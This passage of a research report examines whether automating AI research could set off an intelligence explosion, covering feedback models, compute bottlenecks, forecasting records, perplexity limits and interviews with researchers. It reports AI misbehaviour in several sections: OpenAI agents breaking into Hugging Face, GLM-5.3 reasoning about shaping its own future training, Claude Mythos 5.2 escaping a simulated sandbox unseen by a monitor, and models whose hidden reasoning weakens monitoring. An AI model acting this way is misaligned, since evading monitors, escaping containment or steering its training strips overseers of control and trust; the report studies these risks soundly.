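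Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three areas of AI, which gives an *r* of about 1.4, and assume that efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. From these figures, they calculate that after full automation, and with no other bottlenecks, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

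Their equation is slightly more general than the one above:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

*E* is current research effort, *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *λ* measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time. The returns to research are *λ*/*β*, and the simpler equation is the case where *λ* is 1. Chan and colleagues use a *λ* of 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. This is a strange assumption, because people working in parallel tend to duplicate one another's work, and Tadepalli's model doesn't allow a *λ* above 1. With a *λ* of 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years, which is still extremely fast, so the result depends much more on whether *r* is really 1.4 and stays there than on *λ*.

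Agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because few people work on the question. Eth and Davidson helped write the 22-author paper by Chan and colleagues, as did OpenAI's Pachocki and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Whitfill helped write several of the others. The papers mostly use the same family of equations, and often the same data.

### Ideas get harder to find

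In most fields, researchers have to work harder and harder for the same amount of progress. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented this in 2020 for computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, and Chan and colleagues list it first among the forces that could hold back an intelligence explosion. AI developers have already used up some of their easy gains. Tadepalli points out that they have learned to remove duplicated text from training data and to balance a model's size against the amount of data, and they can't make those discoveries again.

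The usual reply is that *r* already accounts for this. Chip companies kept progressing by hiring ever more people, whereas automated AI research gets its extra researchers from its own results. An *r* above 1 means new researchers arrive faster than ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues estimate that, after full automation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would expand the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

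This reply holds only if *r* stays near its past value under conditions nobody has seen. Economists have tested these equations mainly on growth of a few percent a year. Researchers also have to solve some problems in a fixed order, so a million AI researchers might all have to wait for one result.

Gains may also run out where AI is most useful. If software already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed, for example, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster. They think this is likely to cause growth spurts that end once the easy parts are done and the remaining work slows progress.

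### Experiments need compute

An AI researcher with a good idea still has to test it, which often means training a model. If a company gets a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers may have to wait to run their tests.

Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, a formula for how much output a mix of inputs yields. Let *K* be compute for experiments and *L* be research labor, human or AI, with both set to 1 at the start. If the two have equal weight, research output is

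F = (½ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The number *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. When it is above 1, extra labor can make up for a lack of compute. When it is below 1, the two are poor substitutes. With *σ* = 0.5, the formula simplifies to

F = 2KL/(K + L)

If *K* stays at 1, output is 2L/(L + 1), which approaches 2 as *L* grows but never reaches it. Unlimited AI labor would therefore at most double the pace of research. The table shows how many times faster research would go for three values of *σ*.

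| Increase in research labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 5.3 | 30 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.998 | 8.3 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No limit |

For any *σ* below 1, the limit on the speed-up with equal weights is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). It rises steeply as *σ* approaches 1, reaching 512 at *σ* = 0.9. So a shortage of compute can rule out an endless speed-up and still allow a very large one. People who argue about whether compute is a bottleneck need to say how tight they think it is.

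Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, and the companies used far more compute per employee, as would be expected if the two are good substitutes. The resulting estimate of *σ* is 2.58, which would leave room for an intelligence explosion.

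Whitfill and Wu's second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that useful experiments have to grow in size along with a company's largest training runs, because a trick that works in a small model may fail in a huge one. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute got cheaper. Companies still didn't replace experiments with staff, which suggests that they couldn't. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

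The two versions disagree because they measure different things, and it isn't obvious which is right. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first. However, if raw compute were the correct measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely.

Both versions rely on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess how much compute went into research, and they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, so they admit that the estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The two figures may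 not count the same things, and a wrong ratio wouldn't distort the results if it were constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

The first version is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, *σ* fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results of such checks qualitatively similar, but an explosion eventually stalls when *σ* is below 1. With equal weights, research could still speed up roughly 300-fold before stalling.

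In their summary of the paper, Eth and Davidson answer the compute objection by saying that better algorithms have also made experiments more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps if useful experiments stay the same size, but not in Whitfill and Wu's second version, where the same algorithms make the largest models effectively larger and the experiments have to grow with them.

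A more promising answer is that researchers could learn more from small experiments. If models a thousandth of the usual size were informative enough, a company could run a thousand times as many tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models to large ones and may find better ways to do so. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, though, a single improvement raises the pace without removing the bottleneck. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to sustain the explosion.

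### Training time and chip supply

Training a leading model can take three months or more, which could set a minimum length for each round of improvement. In the example with *r* = 1.5, the eighth doubling takes only 2.4 months. If every doubling needed a new training run of at least three months, the limit would make little difference over the first ten doublings, which would take 4.6 years instead of 4.4. Twenty doublings would take 7.1 years instead of 4.8. From the eighth doubling on, efficiency would grow at a constant rate of 16-fold per year.

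Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves a more general result about what he calls the generation time, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. However much each round adds, AI ability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. But ability can still grow faster than any exponential, as it would if it rose by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while generation times were falling, then settle into a very fast exponential, and finally level off. He warns that even without an explosion, AI that made research ten times faster could be dangerous.

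*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats the length of the development cycle as a limit once research is moving fast. In its model, companies that share improvements can set off an acceleration together even if none could do so alone. An estimate based on a single company's research could therefore miss an industry-wide acceleration.

Companies have some ways around slow training. They can keep training an existing model instead of starting from scratch, or use more efficient methods to bring a new model to the same ability sooner. Chan and colleagues accept that it is unclear how far either approach can go.

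New chips arrive more slowly than new models because chip factories take years to build. The feedback equation already assumes that no new chips arrive, so the number of AI researchers is limited by how many today's chips could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers, each doing a day's work every day.

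Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the estimate is between 2 million and 200 million AI researchers. This assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models and that OpenAI would use all of this capacity for research. Even the low figure is far more than the thousands of researchers leading companies now employ, so a shortage of chips seems more likely to limit experiments than a shortage of researchers.

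AI might also help relieve the shortage. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, argue that AI could improve chip technology and later take over chip production. These feedback loops would probably start more gradually, but they could continue even if software gains quickly ran out. They depend on factories, power and political permission. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

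### Acceleration before full automation

The feedback equation starts from the day AI can do all the research. Two of the 2026 models address whether AI progress could become self-reinforcing while people still do part of the work.

Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it can do on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Earlier models merged the two. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

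If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster but then has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labor over more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to research are above 1 for both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli's main estimates of these returns are 1.07 for efficiency, as shown in the table above, and 3.45 for capability, inferred from how quickly AI has progressed to longer tasks.

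To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from ranges based on published evidence. Both kinds of returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the chosen ranges, and the model leaves out compute for experiments. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs together.

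Cunningham and colleagues ask how much AI would have to help researchers today for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. In their model, this happens if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the returns to research, how much research effort rises with AI's ability, and how much that ability rises with efficiency. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They set the returns to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year, and estimate the effect of efficiency on ability at 6.5. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive (1 divided by 6.5).

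Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual gain per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a Claude model from February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. Anthropic staff later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

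This suggests that AI progress wasn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, but the conclusion depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate in which software efficiency, counted more broadly, grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That figure roughly doubles the returns to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which a gain of 9% would exceed. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think each extra point of ability now helps researchers more than it used to. They ask AI companies to publish figures on spending and productivity that would show how close the threshold is.

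## Would faster progress be unpredictable?

Fast progress can be easy to foresee. For decades, the number of transistors on a leading chip doubled about every two years, and chipmakers planned their factories around the next doubling. So even if AI speeds up its own development, the results might still be predictable, depending on what people are trying to foresee. Forecasters can say a fair amount about how well the next model will predict text, less about what it will be able to do, and very little about how it will behave in a new situation.

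### How fast AI will advance

The best evidence for predictability comes from pretraining, in which a model repeatedly guesses the next token of a text. Its *loss* measures how bad the guesses are. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, provided that the model and its training data grow too:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

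Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute used for training, and *C₀* is a constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. Some of the trends in the paper held over a ten-millionfold range. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) later said that the company had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

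A scaling law like this predicts the loss for a given amount of compute and a given training method. It doesn't predict when someone will find a better method, and automating AI research would change that timing. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper that fitted scaling laws to past models, estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every 2 to 22 months. A year of better methods therefore has the same effect as using about 1.5 times as much compute at the slow end of that range, and 64 times as much at the fast end.

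In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Someone extending the old trend by ten months would have expected a fall of about 0.02, but the new trend gives 0.13.

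This doesn't contradict the scaling laws, because more compute or better methods could explain the faster fall. But it does show that a law about compute doesn't predict when progress will happen. The break may also be partly an illusion. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

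Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier break in the trend to April 2024, after which the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast as before. Growth in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete sped up by 40% that October. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Progress was fairly regular before and after the new method arrived, but the earlier trend did not indicate that a faster one was coming. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the two measures may share a flaw, so their agreement on 2024 may not be independent confirmation.

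If AI came to do all the research, the pace of progress could become much harder to predict, because small differences in the returns to research, *r*, would lead to very different timetables. Suppose software efficiency first doubles in 12 months. The first two doublings would take 23 months with an *r* of 1.1 and 25 months with an *r* of 0.9. Current measurements are far too rough to distinguish between those two values of *r*, yet twenty doublings would take 12 years with the higher value and 46 years with the lower one.

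### How earlier forecasts turned out

In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. About half were experts in fields such as AI, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting other events. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute compared their predictions with what had happened by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result.

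| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 21% | 9% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 9% | 2% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the people with the best general forecasting records did worse than the experts. The four failures aren't independent, because two of the four results are about mathematics and anyone who failed to foresee reasoning models would have got both wrong.

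Some forecasts made in 2025 overestimated the speed of progress instead. That March, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In September 2026, he said it was writing "most" of the code at major AI companies. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described an intelligence explosion within about two years. When they graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress on the things they could measure was about 65% as fast as they had expected.

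These forecasts cover much shorter periods than the ones from 2022, so it's unclear whether people had become better at forecasting or just had an easier task. The errors are also hard to correct for, because their direction seems to depend on who is forecasting and when. If forecasters had always expected progress to be too slow, readers could simply move every predicted date earlier.

Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, calculated that the length of tasks AI could complete was growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' compute and they could no longer expand it so quickly. The argument is sensible and may yet turn out right, but it was about reinforcement learning, and pretraining then sped up. The UK AI Security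 Institute (AISI), a government research body, has also found that recent models exceeded its earlier trends for the length of cybersecurity tasks they could complete.

All these forecasts covered a period in which people did most of the research. They can't show how well anyone would forecast an intelligence explosion, but forecasting one is unlikely to be easier.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

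Researchers could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still not know what the model can do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' results. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic problems right until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), when accuracy rose sharply. If abilities really arrive like this, a company could train a slightly larger model and find that it can do something dangerous that the last one couldn't do at all.

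Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the model gets each digit right with probability *p*. If only a perfect answer counts, the model's score is

p^10

At *p* = 0.6 the score is 0.6%, at 0.8 it is 11%, and at 0.95 it is 60%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, most of the sudden jump disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

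Later work did not fully support them. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tests, models do no better than guessing until their pretraining loss falls below a certain level, even when the scoring gives partial credit. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small models further on the task itself, which made the jump appear earlier. They could then sometimes predict whether a model with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That is useful, but companies plan runs with ten or a hundred times as much compute.

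Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right about most of the examples from 2022. Their argument is less reassuring about agents, because in many real tasks a near miss is worth nothing. An agent that has to get 50 steps right to break into a company's systems will succeed 0.5% of the time if it is 90% reliable at each step, and 61% of the time if it is 99% reliable. Someone who counted only successful break-ins would have seen almost none and then a great many, but they could have predicted the jump by measuring the individual steps.

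### What a steady measure can miss

In late 2026, AI companies began to discuss using pretraining loss, usually expressed as *perplexity*, to decide when to slow down. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and proposed that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and supported perplexity as a measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

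Perplexity can miss large improvements in AI, although it has the appeal of being a single number that doesn't max out the way most tests do. Mowshowitz points out that, in OpenAI's own figures, perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from training after the pretraining stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

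It is also hard to tell from a model's perplexity which abilities it will have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among the OpenAI team behind that model, quotes one member making a similar point, that lower loss means greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

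Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who helped discover the scaling laws in 2020, replied for the company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But he thinks a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Pachocki had raised the first problem himself. He also acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and that nobody knows how low it can go.

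Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* how easily a company could game a perplexity limit. It could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to every Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would pass any limit. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

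Their other objection is that companies under a perplexity limit would keep discovering better training methods without using them in larger models. If the limit were lifted after a year, or if one company broke it, a year's worth of discoveries could go into the next model all at once. So a limit could make AI progress look smooth for a while and then produce the kind of jump it was meant to prevent. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal because it would provide more time, but they would like it to restrict new training methods as well.

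### How the models will behave

A model can be exactly as capable as its makers predicted and still do something they didn't expect, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Automating AI research adds a difficulty, because a flaw in one model could pass to the models it helps build. Companies use AI to write code, produce training data and grade other models' answers.

A 2025 experiment shows that this can happen in ways that are hard to spot. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favor owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favorite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect disappeared when the two models were built from different bases, so a company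 could avoid this route by using a different base for each model.

Inheritance could also make behavior easier to predict. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behavior companies aim for in today's models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. If that's right, good behavior should carry over as well as bad, and we can learn something about future models by studying today's. A flaw could still cause trouble later if it is too rare or too well hidden for anyone to notice in the first model.

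Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deceptive behavior, found a possible early sign of a model trying to influence what later training would teach it. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe noticing, in transcripts of routine tests, that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect later training. For example, it considered that a bad action might be reinforced and so become more likely in future. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the tests didn't mention training or future models.

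In the examples Apollo found, GLM-5.3 seemed to reason that it was protecting goals its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman guess that this habit developed during reinforcement learning, where a model can benefit from working out how the grader will score it. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training was over, so that training wouldn't change those goals. The examples are far from proof that any model has done this successfully. But a model that did would behave well in the tests people use to predict its behavior, making those tests poor evidence.

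### Whether people would notice in time

Højmark and Newman could find this pattern because GLM-5.3 wrote its reasoning in words they could read. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this advantage might be fragile. AISI reached a similar view in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), after interviewing 25 experts. It described more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, although existing methods still mostly worked well. The experts disagreed about one of the most serious of these, a switch to models that reason entirely in internal states that people can't read.

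By December, several of the properties that make monitoring possible had begun to weaken, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), says that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". So AISI had foreseen the direction of the change but underestimated its speed, much like the forecasters of 2022.

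凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems. A model's written reasoning reveals less as the model becomes able to do more without writing it down.

In another test, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox (a closed environment that restricts what a model can reach) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. In AISI's earlier test of a pre-release version with its safeguards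 off, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Still, a newer model that AISI identifies only by a code name reached 32%, also well above the earlier models.

When monitoring is weak, people learn about a model's surprising behavior later, perhaps after the model has already helped to train the next one, but the behavior itself is no more erratic. Speed matters most here because, if new models arrive every few weeks, researchers may not find out that their monitor no longer works on a model until the company has replaced it.

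People outside the companies learn even later. The break in OpenAI's loss curve dates from February 2026, but the public saw the figures only in November. The figures also included an internal model well ahead of anything OpenAI had released. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't see inside AI companies, and proposes regular figures on how much research AI does, how well people oversee its actions and where the compute goes.

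Outside inspectors can help, within limits. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Secrecy therefore explains some of what looks unpredictable to the public, but not all of it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about what it meant.

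### How quickly society would feel the effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that even if AI research became very fast, most people would feel its effects slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products as separate stages. Adoption depends on how quickly people, organizations and laws can change. Electric power took about forty years to transform factories, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. Even if a better model came out every month, a hospital wouldn't replace its procedures that often, especially if mistakes could kill patients.

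Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI can't learn everything inside a computer. Developers of self-driving cars had to gather experience on real roads, and had to do it gradually because crashes were unacceptable. If the same holds for medicine or law, having a thousand times as many AI researchers wouldn't make useful applications arrive a thousand times faster.

This is a good argument that many effects will be gradual, which would give people time to respond to the ones they didn't foresee. But gradual effects can still be unpredictable, and Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that by "normal" they don't mean predictable. Cars and social media spread over years, and hardly anyone foresaw how they would affect cities or politics.

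Slow adoption also offers less protection when AI can have effects without anyone outside the company adopting it. Hugging Face, for example, didn't choose to let OpenAI's agents in. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research the day they finish training it, without waiting for customers or regulators, so the feedback people worry about would happen in one of the few parts of the economy where adoption is quick.

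Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to their opponents on this point than the titles of their work suggest. In November 2025, they and several of the people behind *AI 2027* published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology for now, but that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

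## What AI researchers say when asked

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* argue publicly about AI research automation. Most AI researchers don't argue about it in public, so their views are known only from interviews and surveys. In long interviews on the subject, most call it a serious risk. But when a survey lets researchers name whatever worries them most about AI, very few mention the speed of its development.

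### Twenty-five long interviews

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed their 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Field and colleagues found seven through a search for papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and contacts from a training program in AI safety. They asked early participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 took part.

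Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make other risks worse. One company researcher called it "kind of like a superset worry". In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would advance faster than anyone could understand or control it, which is almost exactly the public worry this report covers. Six people thought that whoever automated research first could pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

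Participants compared automated research with other AI risks only after they had discussed how such automation might happen, heard a definition of an intelligence explosion and talked about its dangers. The figure of 20 out of 25 therefore reflects what researchers say after thinking about the subject at length. Severin Field identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted participants' overall positions from the transcripts, so another reader might have counted differently.

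### Signs the researchers would look for

Field and colleagues also asked what would show that AI was about to speed up its own development. Coding came up most often, in eight interviews. A professor at a Chinese university would take notice if a model wrote 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a software library for building AI. A company researcher was waiting for AI to manage tasks that take a person 40 hours, and guessed that this would take five more doublings in task length at four months each, which works out to spring 2027.

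Others wanted a demonstration, such as AI training a small model by itself, or a tenfold rise in researchers' productivity. A PhD student set a harder test, in which AI would have to propose a new approach to the later stages of training and show that it works on a model with 30 billion parameters.

Another company researcher would watch for people losing the ability to understand how models work or to read their reasoning. Eventually, a model might do things it couldn't explain to people. AISI found that newer models solve hard problems without writing down any working, which suggests that part of this has begun.

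Outsiders could miss most of these signs. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep models that can speed up AI research for internal use, and four expected a public release. (The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for secrecy, 17 of 25, without explaining the difference.) Participants said companies would want to protect their lead and might earn more by using scarce chips for research than by serving customers. Those who expected a release pointed out that AI companies need revenue to satisfy investors.

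### Company researchers and academics

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. The professor thought much of that work is a huge search through possible model settings, which AI can do given enough compute.

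Participants explained the divide in several ways. A former company researcher said people inside the labs have watched the objections of two and four years ago turn out to be false. Some participants noted that strong believers leave universities to join AI companies. The more skeptical ones added that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors.

Academics have incentives too. One PhD student said that anyone at a university who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared losing funding. Company researchers said they discussed the subject regularly and that their leaders encouraged it.

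All of these explanations could be partly true, and the interviews can't separate them. The best evidence comes from the four people who had left AI companies, because they had seen the work from inside but no longer depended on those employers. Their views of the path were mixed, but with only four people, that is at most a hint that inside knowledge doesn't lead to agreement.

### What the skeptics doubt

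Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but doubts about *explosive* growth came up in 16 interviews. Eleven people mentioned compute as a limit, which is also the main objection in the economic models, and five mentioned data.

Fifteen researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. The PhD student who set the 30-billion-parameter test doubted that current language models could produce "paradigm shifting ideas", partly because even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell in advance which ideas those are. The student added that models tend to learn what is typical in their training data rather than what is exceptional.

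This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace the best researchers, but a weaker one to doubt that it will speed up AI development. The same student thought AI would find ways to make pretraining significantly more efficient within a year or two. Many small improvements could speed up progress considerably, even if people still supplied the rare big idea.

A company researcher raised a different objection, that people talk about self-improvement as if "one day somebody will try it and get it working". The researcher thought it was already happening, gradually and in plain view. Newman, Khan and colleagues describe a similar view in *When AI Builds AI*, their report on an expert workshop held in July 2025. Some observers expect the use of AI in research to lead to rapid acceleration, while others see "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

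This disagreement may come from how people picture AI in general. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics, and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, which people can always switch off. Those in the other see advanced AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will probably see a coding agent as a better version of the software that programmers have always used.

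Field suggests that much skepticism about catastrophic risk comes from not knowing the research. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that staying switched on would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. People who knew the concept were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. A good part of that correlation may come from the roughly ten respondents who were AI safety researchers, since they know the terms and worry about the risks.

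Reading about the risks also barely changed anyone's mind. Field gave each person one of four short texts, including a vivid scenario of rapid AI progress. One reader understood the argument but rejected it, replying that extending trends this way would eventually give us transistors smaller than the smallest meaningful length in physics.

### Is the argument for an intelligence explosion correct?

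The largest survey to ask researchers about AI speeding up AI development is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues. The October 2023 survey described an argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought there was an "about even chance" (41–60%) that the argument was broadly correct, the same median as in 2016 and 2022.

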